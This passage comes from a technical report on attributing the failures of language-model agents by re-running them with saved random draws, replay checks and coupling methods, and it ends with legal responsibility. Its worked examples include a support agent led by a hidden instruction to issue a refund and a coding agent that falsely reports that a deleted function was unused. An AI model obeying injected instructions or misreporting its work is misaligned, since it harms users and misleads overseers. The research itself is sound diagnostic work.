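The 0.12 equals the sufficient indirect effect only by coincidence. It comes from comparing selling with the agent's usual behaviour during a shock, whereas the indirect effect compares the agent's behaviour with and without a shock. If the agent sold during every shock, its action would contribute 0 in this table, because selling would be its usual behaviour. But the sufficient indirect effect would rise to 0.18 and the necessary one to 0.36. The table counts the agent's predictable reaction as part of the bad luck of having a shock, so the fund cannot use the split to measure how much of the shock's effect came through the agent.

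Its advantage is that it needs only average outcomes for each state and action, with no assumption about how a particular day would have gone under another action. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state, by using the history of observations in place of the state.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, find another weakness. In their example, an agent acts at random, and its first action leads to one of two branches. On one branch the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, and on the other a fair coin decides. Both branches are worth 0.5 on average, so the first action's advantage is 0 whichever branch it leads to, even in a run where the last action then produces the reward. Li and colleagues instead compute Shapley values in which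 the players are one agent's actions at different times. Their method gives the first action more credit when the last action produced the reward than when the coin did, and it gives the last action no credit when the coin did.

They also avoid some of the unrealistic combinations. When a replaced action leads to a state that differs from the record, the agent's later actions come from its policy in the new state, unless they are also replaced. But the method needs an assumption about individual cases. Li and colleagues assume that what happens after one action carries no information about what would have happened after another, which conflicts with noise monotonicity. Their assumption would leave the critical patient's chance of being stable under treatment 2 at the usual 0.5.

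## Measuring effects by re-running a language-model agent

In the earlier examples, investigators had to infer what would have happened under another action, because nobody can repeat a trading day or an illness. When the agent is software, an engineer can restore a run to any step, change that step, and let the program continue from there.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities it has just computed. If an engineer saves these random draws, the draws and the text the agent reads together determine what it does next. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, use this to train agents that answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The search tool and the program that grades the answers involve no chance, so the agent's decisions and its random draws determine the whole run.

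We can then compute nested counterfactuals by re-running the agent. Suppose a search result, R, influences both the agent's decision to issue a refund and its later email, and we want to measure only the part of an earlier change's effect that passes through R and the refund decision. In data from ordinary runs, R would be a recanting witness, because it would need one value for the decision and another for the email. With saved draws, we run the agent with and without the earlier change and keep both versions of R. We then run it a third time, showing it the changed version when it decides on the refund and the original version when it writes the email. We inferred this procedure from the definition of a recanting witness, which the studies of re-run agents below do not discuss.

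### Where re-running stops

The procedure works only for what the engineer can restore. If the agent emails a customer, the reply depends on the customer's state of mind, which the engineer cannot restore. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as limits on such comparisons. This implies, though the survey does not say so, that the recanting witness problem returns wherever the agent interacts with people, markets or live websites. In the bank-failure example, the market state would still need to take two values at once, even if the fund could re-run its agent perfectly.

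An engineer can replace a live website with a saved copy, or a market with a simulator. But simulators that fit all the data can still give different results for individual cases, like the two models that no experiment can tell apart. In an example from *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), the noise has the same spread in every direction. A simulator that rotates this noise by a different angle for each action fits the data as well as one that never rotates it, but the two give different counterfactuals.

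Some steps, such as a bank transfer, are also unsafe to repeat. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, argues that a re-run should block them and record each blocked step. Without that record, readers can't tell that the estimated effect leaves out some of the possible runs.

### Reading the transcript instead

Instead of re-running the agent, researchers can more easily give a language model the transcript of a failed run and ask which step caused the failure. On Who&When, a benchmark for this task, the best early methods identified the exact step only about 14 percent of the time. *DeFA* (2026) reports 22 to 27 percent for a method that reads the transcript one step at a time, and about 60 percent if an answer within three steps of the correct one counts.

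Larger models do not reliably do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse on the shorter transcripts than a 0.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. On the longer transcripts, closed-source models only modestly outperformed much smaller open ones.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which step was decisive. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes human labels for this step as costly and often ambiguous. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids the ambiguity by using planted mistakes. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers insert one mistake into a successful run and keep the case only if the run then fails. They collected 12,326 failures this way. The cause of each is much clearer than in a natural failure, but planted mistakes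 may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

### Replacing a step with a better one

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests a step in a failed run by trying to repair it. A language model receives the step, its context and feedback on the failure, and proposes three small corrections. The method substitutes each correction for the original step and reruns the later steps. The step scores 1 if any correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

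The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs on four benchmarks, but it executed the corrected runs only for programming problems. For arithmetic and two kinds of web research, it predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, so 354 of the 555 repairs are predictions.

A score of 1 means that a better step could have made the run succeed, which is what a developer needs to know to make a repair. It is weaker evidence that the step caused the failure, because a correction to the last step could supply the right answer whichever earlier step went wrong. The score also depends on the number of attempts. If each correction has a 20 percent chance of working, a step scores 1 about 49 percent of the time with three attempts and 89 percent with ten.

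### Drawing a step again

*Causal Agent Replay*, from June 2026, examines how the outcome would vary if the same agent made the same decision again. In its example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The developer wants to know which of these steps to fix.

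The method offers five interventions on a step:

- draw the action again from the agent's unchanged policy
- force a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the message history
- switch to another model from that step onwards

After the intervention, the agent makes all its later decisions afresh. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of how often the outcome is bad, with a confidence interval.

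To attribute a failure, the method redraws each step in turn while keeping the earlier steps as recorded. The size of the resulting change is misleading because redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. Redrawing an irrelevant greeting at the start can seem to have a large effect, since it gives the agent another chance to avoid the real mistake. The method therefore uses a locus rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the refund example, redrawing the decision often prevents the refund, but redrawing the call that issues it does not, so the rule selects the decision.

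The locus rule selects only one step, so it poorly describes a failure that needs two mistakes. For these cases, *Causal Agent Replay* estimates Shapley values with the steps as players. The value of a group of steps is the probability of failure when those steps stay as recorded and the agent redraws the others.

In one test, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each goes wrong 30 percent of the time when redrawn. The probability of failure is 1 with both steps as recorded, 0.3 if the agent redraws one of them, and 0.09 if it redraws both. Redrawing the second step lowers this probability by 0.7. Redrawing the first lowers it by 0.91, because the second step changes too. These effects add up to 1.61, but redrawing both steps lowers the probability by only 0.91. The Shapley value of each step is the average of the reduction from redrawing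 it when the other is kept (0.7) and when the other is also redrawn (0.21), which is 0.455. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for an irrelevant third step.

In another test, only the second of three steps was decisive, and the locus rule selected it. Both tests use small synthetic models with a known answer. They show that the program calculates what it should, but they provide little evidence about its accuracy on real failures. The demonstrations also use mock tools with no side effects.

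### A chain with two idle steps

The locus rule works around the redrawing of later steps, while Mahale's September 2026 draft paper removes the problem by reusing the recorded draws. The paper compares the marginal total effect, measured by redrawing a step and giving every later step fresh randomness, with the common-random-numbers total effect, measured by redrawing the step but reusing the recorded draws for later steps.

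Mahale tests both on a chain of four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. The first is an idle step, a coin flip that affects nothing. The second is a retrieval, also a coin flip. The third is another idle step, and the fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieval's value with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call. In the recorded run, the retrieval was 1 and the tool call copied it, so the outcome was 1.

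| Step | Effect with fresh draws | Effect with recorded draws | Direct part | Mediated part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With fresh draws, redrawing the first idle step also flips the retrieval's coin again. The average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, as it does when we redraw the retrieval itself. Mahale proves that the two steps have the same marginal effect on every possible run of this chain, so more re-runs would not distinguish them.

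When we reuse the recorded draws, changing an idle step does not change the outcome. Redrawing the retrieval still lowers the average outcome from 1 to 0.5, because the tool call copies whatever the retrieval returns. If we redraw the retrieval but hold the tool call at its recorded value of 1, the average outcome is 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The mediated effect is the remaining −0.25. There is no interaction to assign because the outcome is a plain average.

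The direct effect involves a combination that the agent would seldom produce, because when the new retrieval is 0, the tool call is 1 with a probability of only 0.1. Mahale recommends reporting this probability and, when it is small, treating the mediated effect as uncertain. In a real system, the combination might not make sense, for example if the recorded tool call refunds an order that the new search did not find.

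### When the decisive step scores zero

In about one run in ten, the tool call is 1 minus the retrieval, and the outcome is 0.5 whether the retrieval is 0 or 1. With the recorded draws, the retrieval therefore has a total effect of exactly zero, like the idle steps.

The retrieval still acts on the outcome in these runs. Its direct effect has a magnitude of 0.25, but a mediated effect of equal magnitude and opposite sign cancels it. The marginal effect is also zero. Mahale found this reversal in 9.74 percent of 20,000 simulated runs.

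The two routes cancel exactly only because they have equal weight. Mahale tried five other weights and found no exact zeros, but the total effect can still be small. If the retrieval has a weight of 0.6 and the tool call 0.4, for example, the total effect in a reversed run has a magnitude of only 0.1. Anyone calling a step irrelevant should therefore check that its direct and mediated effects are both zero.

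A step also scores zero if redrawing it always returns the same action, as with the agent that always sells. In that case the redraws have not tested the step, so Mahale reports how often a redrawn action differs from the original.

### Two defensible answers about the same run

Mahale also applied the locus rule to 60 runs of the chain, and it selected the tool call every time. In 52 of those runs, the retrieval had the largest common-random-numbers effect, so the two methods disagreed. The chain's formulas imply that the other eight runs, where the methods agreed, are the runs in which the tool call reversed the retrieval.

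Mahale considers both answers defensible. The tool call is the last point where the outcome could still change, and the retrieval is the step whose own value accounted for most of the difference in outcome. A developer adding a final safety check needs to know about the tool call, while one fixing the source of the error needs to know about the retrieval.

But in this chain the locus rule selects the step that executes the refund, and *Causal Agent Replay* treats blaming that step as a mistake in the refund example. The rule selects it because the tool call is slightly random, so redrawing it has a small effect of −0.05. Whether that effect counts depends on the number of re-runs. With 20, typically only two outcomes would change, and a 95 percent bootstrap interval would still include zero, so the rule would probably select the retrieval. With 200, it would select the tool call. More re-runs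 should only make the answer more precise, but here they can change which step the rule selects.

Mahale planned to test whether ordinary logs can be used to identify the steps that matter in a live system. The study would have ranked steps by duration, by amount of text produced and by whether they were the final action, then compared these rankings with the steps' causal effects. No suitable system was available, so Mahale published the plan without results. The comparison of the two total effects therefore comes from a synthetic chain.

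### Identical probabilities, different counterfactual tokens

Reusing a random draw is less simple for a language model than for a coin flip, because the result depends on how the program turns random numbers into tokens. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) shows how much this can matter for a model with two possible answers. Suppose the model answers "yes" to one prompt with probability 0.3 and to another with probability 0.5, and it has just answered "yes" to the first. With the same random draw, it would certainly have answered "no" to the second prompt under one sampling program and "yes" under another. Both programs produce exactly the right probabilities for each prompt.

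Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, conclude that we need only a changed model's token probabilities to predict how it will behave, but we also need the exact sampling mechanism to work out what it would have written in place of a particular sentence.

A coupling is a rule that links the random choices in two runs. Suppose a model chooses among four tokens, and a change to an earlier step alters their probabilities:

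| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Altered run | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Inverse-transform sampling arranges the tokens along a line from 0 to 1, like the patient's possible states in the sepsis example. The original run produced C, which covered the stretch from 0.4 to 0.7. In the altered run, B covers exactly that stretch, so reusing the same random number always gives B, even though the probabilities of B and C have not changed.

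Gumbel-max sampling adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, prefer it because it has counterfactual stability, which means the choice can switch only to a token whose probability has risen relative to that of the original choice. Here C could switch to A but never to B.

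Maximal coupling makes the two runs agree as often as their probabilities allow. The chance of each counterfactual token, given that the original was C, is then:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-transform sampling, in the order A, B, C, D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gumbel-max sampling | 0.23 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Maximal coupling | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent fresh draw | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Only some quantities depend on the choice of coupling. Surio and colleagues prove that the average difference between the original and altered runs is the same under any coupling, as long as each run by itself follows the model's probabilities. A better coupling only makes the estimate of this average more precise.

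With a recanting witness, however, even an average path-specific effect can depend on the coupling. Suppose the witness in the bank-failure example is a language model's report instead of the market. The model reports disorder with probability 0.7 after a failure and 0.3 otherwise. The unknown t is now the probability that it would report disorder in both cases, which is 0.3 with Gumbel-max sampling and 0.21 with independent draws. We can infer from the earlier formula that the necessary indirect effect is 0.096 with Gumbel-max sampling and 0.107 with independent draws, so saved draws determine this effect only for the sampler that produced them.

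Beckers doubts that the sampler should matter. If a program seeds its random number generator from the time of day, the model's output for a different prompt could depend on whether it was run on Tuesday or Wednesday, which has nothing to do with the model as people understand it. Beckers proposes treating the model as truly random. To find out what it might have output for a different prompt, we run it on that prompt as many times as we like.

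This is a sensible way to interpret a single question to a chatbot, but it works less well for finding a cause in a long agent run. Under Beckers's rule, a variable keeps its recorded value if its direct causes keep theirs, and otherwise gets a fresh draw. An agent usually rereads its whole message history at every step, so changing one word in an idle step would give every later token a fresh draw, and the idle step could again look as important as the decisive one. Shared draws seem better for this purpose, as long as researchers name the sampler when they report the result.

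### Keeping the draws aligned

The re-run needs to use the same random numbers as the original run at each matching token, and starting both runs from the same seed does not ensure this. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "blue" when asked for its favourite colour and then describes the sea. To find out how it would have continued after "purple", an engineer gives it the question and the altered start of the answer. This input is longer than the original, so a sampler started from the same seed would use its random numbers at the wrong positions. Chatzi and colleagues instead store the state of the random number generator for each token and restore it at the matching position. With the states restored, the model describes lavender in a sentence with the same structure as the original.

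In 4,000 altered answers to real users' questions, text generated with the original random draws stayed closer to the original text than text generated with fresh draws. The same was true of inverse-transform sampling, but the difference was smaller.

The draws can still drift out of alignment when an altered passage has a different length. Surio and colleagues therefore label each draw by its turn, its line and its position in the line. If one run writes a longer search query, both runs return to the same draws at the start of the next line. They measured how strongly the outcomes of paired runs were correlated:

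| Arrangement of the draws | Correlation of outcomes |
|---|---|
| Labelled by turn, line and position | 0.57 |
| One seed for the whole run | 0.29 |
| Independent draws | 0.02 |

They also checked 1,036 decisions against averages from 128 runs each. Among decisions with a noticeable effect, the labelled draws gave the wrong sign for 6.9 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for an existing method with independent draws. The comparison concerns average effects, so it shows a gain in precision but does not test whether the counterfactual for any single run is right.

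Even perfectly aligned draws become less useful as the two texts diverge, because each new token becomes part of the context for all later ones. When Chatzi and colleagues renamed the heroine of a short story from Lyra to Maeve, the next sentence stayed the same, but the ending changed from one in which she loses everything to one in which she gets her lost love back.

Surio and colleagues derive a lower limit on the probability that two continuations stay identical. If moving 1 percent of the probability at every position would turn one run's token distribution into the other's, the limit is (0.99/1.01)^L for L tokens, or about 37 percent for 50 tokens and almost zero for 500. In their experiments, the correlation was 0.72 for decisions that hardly mattered but only 0.21 for those with the largest effects. Shared draws are therefore good for showing that a step made little difference, but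 less helpful for tracing the consequences of a step that changed a lot. The main experiments allowed at most four searches per question, so it is still unclear how well the method works for agents that run for hours.

Mahale recommends maximal coupling to keep the two runs similar. When 18 percent of the probability shifts, it makes them choose the same token 82 percent of the time, whatever the size of the vocabulary. With inverse-transform sampling, they agreed between less than 1 percent and 63 percent of the time in the same tests, which used artificial distributions instead of a language model. But maximal coupling needs the probabilities from both runs, so an ordinary sampler generating a single run could not have used it. Choosing it afterwards replaces the original sampling mechanism with the one that keeps the runs most alike. This is acceptable for estimating an average total effect,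 but for a claim about what a particular run would have done, it adds an assumption that favours small differences.

### Direct and total effects in a real model

Chatzi and colleagues used their method to look for bias in Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They used the model to generate census records for 114 fictional people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated their income using the original random draws. To measure the direct effect of sex on income, they kept the other details that came before income, such as occupation, unchanged. To measure the total effect, they also regenerated the details between sex and income.

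Most incomes stayed the same or fell when the researchers changed a man to a woman, and most stayed the same or rose when they changed a woman to a man. The total effect varied more from person to person than the direct effect. These effects were not visible in the original records, where men and women had exactly the same median income. The results describe the model's invented population, but they show that a direct effect can be measured in a real language model by re-running it.

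### When the same token means something else

Reusing draws makes an agent more likely to repeat the same token, which is a problem if the token's meaning has changed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. We want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to confront the animal. Reusing the draws makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, so it appears brave even though its original choice was cautious.

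They carry over the meaning of the action instead of the token. They classify hiding as cautious, work out how likely a cautious action would be in the jungle given what the agent did in the woods, and then choose among the options that fit. In their tests, this produced actions closer in meaning to the originals than token-level methods did. The answer depends on the categories, which a person or another language model has to choose. For the trading agent, "sell" might count as "reduce risk" or as "follow the crowd", and these labels could lead to opposite predictions about what it would have done on a calm day.

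## Checking that a re-run reproduces the original

Suppose an agent failed a task, and a re-run with one changed step succeeds. If a re-run with nothing changed would also have succeeded, because the restored system differs from the original in some unnoticed way, the changed step deserves no credit. Comparing the altered re-run with an unaltered one, instead of with the record of the original run, removes much of this error. But both re-runs may still start from a situation that the original agent never faced.

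In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) therefore ask researchers to publish a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which a restored run agrees with the original when nothing has been changed. They found no such rate for any of the re-running methods they examined, although *Causal Agent Replay* proposes a similar measure.

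### What a re-run has to reproduce

Pakhomov and Nijkamp separate three properties:

- **Restored state:** the re-run starts from the same files, databases and internal program state as the original.
- **Identical continuation:** with the same random draws and no alteration, the re-run repeats the original exactly.
- **Equality in distribution:** individual re-runs differ, but each result occurs as often as it would from the original state.

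Even when the state is restored correctly, the re-run may differ from the original because the agent may draw new random numbers. Comparing the two runs can also miss an error in the restored state, such as a difference in a file that the agent never opened.

Every estimate requires restoring the original run's state. To estimate what that particular run would have done after a change, we also need a re-run without the change to continue exactly as the original did. Mahale's effects with recorded draws and the method that shows an agent two versions of one search result both require this. To estimate how often runs from this point would fail after a change, we only need re-runs without the change to have the same probability distribution over continuations as the original.

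### Five copies that agreed with one another but not with the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested their own snapshot software on AgentCE-Bench, a set of simulated tasks in which agents use tools. A fixed script, rather than a language model, chose every action. They checked snapshots by comparing hashes, short codes computed from data so that identical data give identical codes. With random tool failures switched off, the snapshots passed all 144 tests. The check also detected all 45 errors they planted in the saved data.

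They then made each tool call fail with a probability of 5 or 20 percent and took snapshots at 24 points partway through tasks. They restored each snapshot into five new processes, all started with the same random seed as the original run. The hashes were identical, and the five copies agreed at all 24 points. But the copies differed from the live continuation at 9 of the 24 points with the lower failure rate and at 20 with the higher one.

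The simulated failures came from a single stream of random numbers, and the snapshot did not record the run's position in it. Suppose the stream begins 0.41, 0.03, 0.77, 0.62, 0.35, and a call fails if its number is below 0.05. A live run that has already used three numbers draws 0.62 and 0.35 next, so its next two calls succeed. A restored copy starts again at 0.41, and its second call fails. All five copies restart the stream from the beginning, so comparing them with one another cannot reveal the error.

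Sharing the seed hardly helped. At the two failure rates, the copies differed from the live run at 38 and 83 percent of the points, compared with the 45 and 84 percent that Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated for runs with unrelated random numbers. When they saved and restored the position of the random-number stream, every difference disappeared at both rates. Runs rebuilt by repeating all the recorded steps from the start also matched the live run every time.

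The final grade never differed in any version of the experiment, because the script retried each failed call until it worked. Comparing only the outcomes would therefore not have shown that the snapshots were imperfect.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp say they did not measure whether such faults change the behaviour of an agent run by a language model. The faults probably would sometimes, since a model might respond to an unexpected failure by trying another tool. After the repair, this script revealed no further difference, but the snapshot may still be incomplete. The 24 points were not a random sample, and even if they had been, 24 matches out of 24 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 percent.

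The certificate concerns an unaltered run. In an altered run, an extra tool call would shift the random draws for every later call. Surio and colleagues reduce this misalignment by labelling each draw, and *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) likewise recommends tying each draw to the event that uses it.

### The certificate depends on what it compares

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They set the random seed either once, as the original settings specified, or again before every step. The number of runs that passed depended on what had to match:

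| What had to match | Seed set once | Seed set before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the failures in the top row occurred because expiry times changed in login tokens, the codes that prove a user has logged in. The changed times altered the printed text but not the final database. The looser checks are still risky for a live agent, because it may react to the printed text. In four other runs, the printed text and the test results matched, but the stored data did not.

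Two restorations of the same run passed even the strictest check, although one had used 20 login tokens and the other had used a single token 20 times. Liu and Lu then logged out of the latest session in each and tried the first token again. It still worked in the restoration with 20 tokens but not in the other.

Requesting a password-reset code also stored a different code in each restoration. Either code would have been valid, so this difference matters only for estimates that require an identical continuation.

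Restoration can also fail without warning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved AppWorld database files back into place, but the program kept using the databases it had in memory and reported no error. They noticed only because they compared the restored data with the original.

### Changing the history or changing the world

After restoring a run, we can change either the history, which is everything the agent reads about the run so far, or the state of the world, such as the files it works on. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) changes only the history. In this study, an agent took over a task using its predecessor's summary. The researchers restored the same snapshot each time and replaced suspect sentences in the summary with neutral filler. As a control, they edited sentences they did not suspect.

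According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, changing only the history gives a controlled direct effect of what the agent is shown, while the world is held as it actually was. If an earlier mistake also damaged the world, this effect does not include that damage.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a function while fixing one bug and writes in its transcript that nothing used the function. In fact, other code needs it. The agent then starts on a second bug in the damaged repository. We re-run it many times from this point and find that it fixes the second bug at these invented rates:

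| | Original transcript | Corrected transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged repository | 35% | 45% |
| Intact repository | 60% | 75% |

Correcting the transcript alone raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. This is the controlled direct effect with the repository held in its damaged state. With an intact repository, it would be 15 points. The total effect of the mistake is 40 points, the difference between success rates of 35 and 75 percent. A developer who edited only the transcript would therefore measure a quarter of the harm.

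We can measure the total effect by correcting both the transcript and the repository, or by forking the run before the deletion and preventing it. Forking also accounts for anything else the agent would have done differently between the deletion and the second bug.

The 45 percent figure comes from an artificial situation, because the corrected transcript describes a function that is no longer in the repository. The agent may notice the contradiction and start investigating, as a trading agent might if its price feed showed stable prices during a crash.

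*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) provides real figures for part of such a table. The researchers gave seven models chains of related bugs, 304 in all. The agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when the researchers replaced all earlier work with correct fixes. They fixed 36.5 percent when they inherited their own earlier edits but started a new conversation, and 36.9 percent when they kept both the edits and the old transcript.

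The state of the repository therefore mattered a great deal, while keeping the transcript made almost no difference on average. But the agents made new edits in each condition, so the transcript comparison does not hold the repository exactly fixed. It also compares a whole transcript with none, which provides little evidence about the effect of one false statement. No condition combined a correct repository with the old transcript, so we cannot tell whether the two interact.

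### Models on someone else's server

A hosted model adds state that the user can't see or restore. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a language model's server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. This shifts the token probabilities slightly, which can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

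The lab asked a model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Saving random draws would not have made the responses match, because the model made none. When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculations, all 1,000 responses were identical.

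The outputs of current commercial models vary too. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 requests to each of 14 commercial deployments, five times a day on two days. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. No deployment returned the same text every time, and 12 changed at least one verdict on whether a document met a requirement. Eight did not accept temperature 0, so some of this variation comes from ordinary sampling. One model gave consistent verdicts within each day but changed one or two of them overnight, so a certificate measured one day may not be valid the next.

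Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tried a hosted model, where none of four repeated calls reproduced the original output. All 34 calls on a server they controlled did. The hosted sample is small, and they could not tell whether the service had used the seed they sent.

Caching, like batching, can be a hidden influence on a re-run. Servers often cache their calculations for the beginning of a request to save time when an agent resends its growing transcript at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) processed requests one at a time, so batching played no part. Repeated runs were identical without the cache, but when it was used, 37 to 82 percent of one small model's runs differed from the uncached version, depending on the numerical precision of the model's weights. Restoring the contents of the cache made the cached runs repeatable, just as restoring the stream's position did for the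 snapshots.

Caching could also bias an experiment that edits the history. The server has to recalculate everything after the edit, while the unedited run can reuse its cache, so the two runs differ in more than the edit. Researchers can avoid this by switching the cache off for both runs.

Anyone who runs an open model can choose software that makes its output repeatable, though Suzuki's runs took 18 percent longer with it. The slowdown can be much larger on a shared server. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56 percent.

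### Comparing many runs instead

If a re-run can't reproduce the original continuation exactly, researchers can compare how often each result occurs. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this for failed runs in a simulated back office. It repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step and checks that every tool result matches the record exactly. It then lets the agent continue five times after a changed action and five times after the original action. The effect is the difference between the two success rates. Without the second group, researchers would credit the change with successes that the agent would have had anyway on another attempt.

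Five runs per group are too few to judge one failure. If half the runs succeed in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25/5), or about 32 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 200 runs per group. Canale and Soulis average over 62 failures. They selected only failures where the original action succeeded in at most one of five re-runs, so their results do not cover failures that were largely bad luck.

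The certificate must also compare frequencies. The original run happened only once, so the reference frequencies must come from further runs that repeat the recorded steps from the start. Similar success rates in two small groups of runs do not show that the restoration works, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to decide in advance how large a difference they will tolerate. Smaller tolerances require more runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that showing two effects to be equal within 5 percentage points could take about 1,500 pairs of runs in an experiment on edited histories that they have designed but not run.

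An effect through a recanting witness depends on how the model's random draws are coupled across runs. Users of a hosted model cannot save and restore those draws, so they cannot determine the effect even with many repeated runs.

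## From causal contribution to responsibility and legal records

Even if investigators could re-run an agent perfectly and measure exactly how much of a harmful effect passed through its actions, they would not know how much to blame the agent or the people who built, configured and used it. Blame also depends on what each party knew, what they should have done and whether they had a real choice, and the structural equations contain none of this.

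### Degrees of responsibility need not add up to one

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. This test fails when several causes are each enough to produce the harm, or when there are more causes than the harm required. In the earlier example of the overfished lake, 100 fishermen took part and 10 would have been enough, so no single fisherman counts as a cause under this test, although together they killed the fish.

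Theories of actual causation, which explain what caused a particular outcome, handle such cases by allowing other changes. Roughly, one man's fishing counts as a cause if it would have made the difference if some of the others had stayed at home. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern quantify this idea as a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the act. Ninety of the other fishermen would have to stay at home before one man's choice mattered, so each man's degree of responsibility is 1/91.

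| | Shapley share of each | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fish, 10 are enough | 1/100 | 1/91 |
| 10 fish, all 10 are needed | 1/10 | 1 |

In the lower row, any one of the ten could have saved the fish by staying at home, so each is fully responsible and their degrees of responsibility add up to 10. Their Shapley shares must add up to the whole effect, so each gets only a tenth, which does not measure how much he could have prevented.

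Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person would expect to have, given the situations they considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Nine marksmen are therefore partly to blame for a death they did not contribute to. The calculation can also use what a person should have believed, which matters for a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug.

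### When a later act breaks the chain

Lawyers also treat some causes differently because of who acted. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe someone who throws a lit cigarette into bracken. Just as the flames are about to die out, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. They say that the stranger, not the smoker, caused the forest fire, but that the smoker would have caused it if a breeze had revived the flames instead. A free, deliberate and informed act by a second person usually breaks the causal chain between the first person's act and the harm, whereas an ordinary natural event does not.

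In both versions the forest burns only if the cigarette and the later event both occur. The formal measures in this report would therefore treat the stranger and the breeze alike.

It is unclear which of them an AI agent resembles. Like the stranger, it chooses among several possible actions. But nobody can sue it, so if its choices broke the chain of causation, its victims might have no one to claim compensation from. Carro and Lagnado call this worry the "responsibility gap", in which people who deploy a sufficiently autonomous system escape responsibility for what it does.

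The doctrine has an exception that seems important for AI. A later act does not excuse someone who had a duty to guard against it. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole jewellery. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but the English Court of Appeal still held the decorator liable, because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out. By the same reasoning, a company with a duty to contain an agent could hardly defend itself by saying that the agent chose to misbehave.

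### A clinician with 73.5 percent of the blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest a way to combine foreseeability with a causal decomposition. In their simulated sepsis case, if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10, the probability of success would have been 0.82 higher. About 26.5 percent of this effect would have come through the AI's later recommendations.

Triantafyllou and colleagues reason that a clinician can be expected to predict how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how the AI will respond, especially if they have never worked with its current version. Leaving out the AI's part gives the clinician 73.5 percent of the blame for the decision instead of all of it. They propose adding this to existing methods, which first identify actions that were critical to the outcome and then assess what each agent could have predicted.

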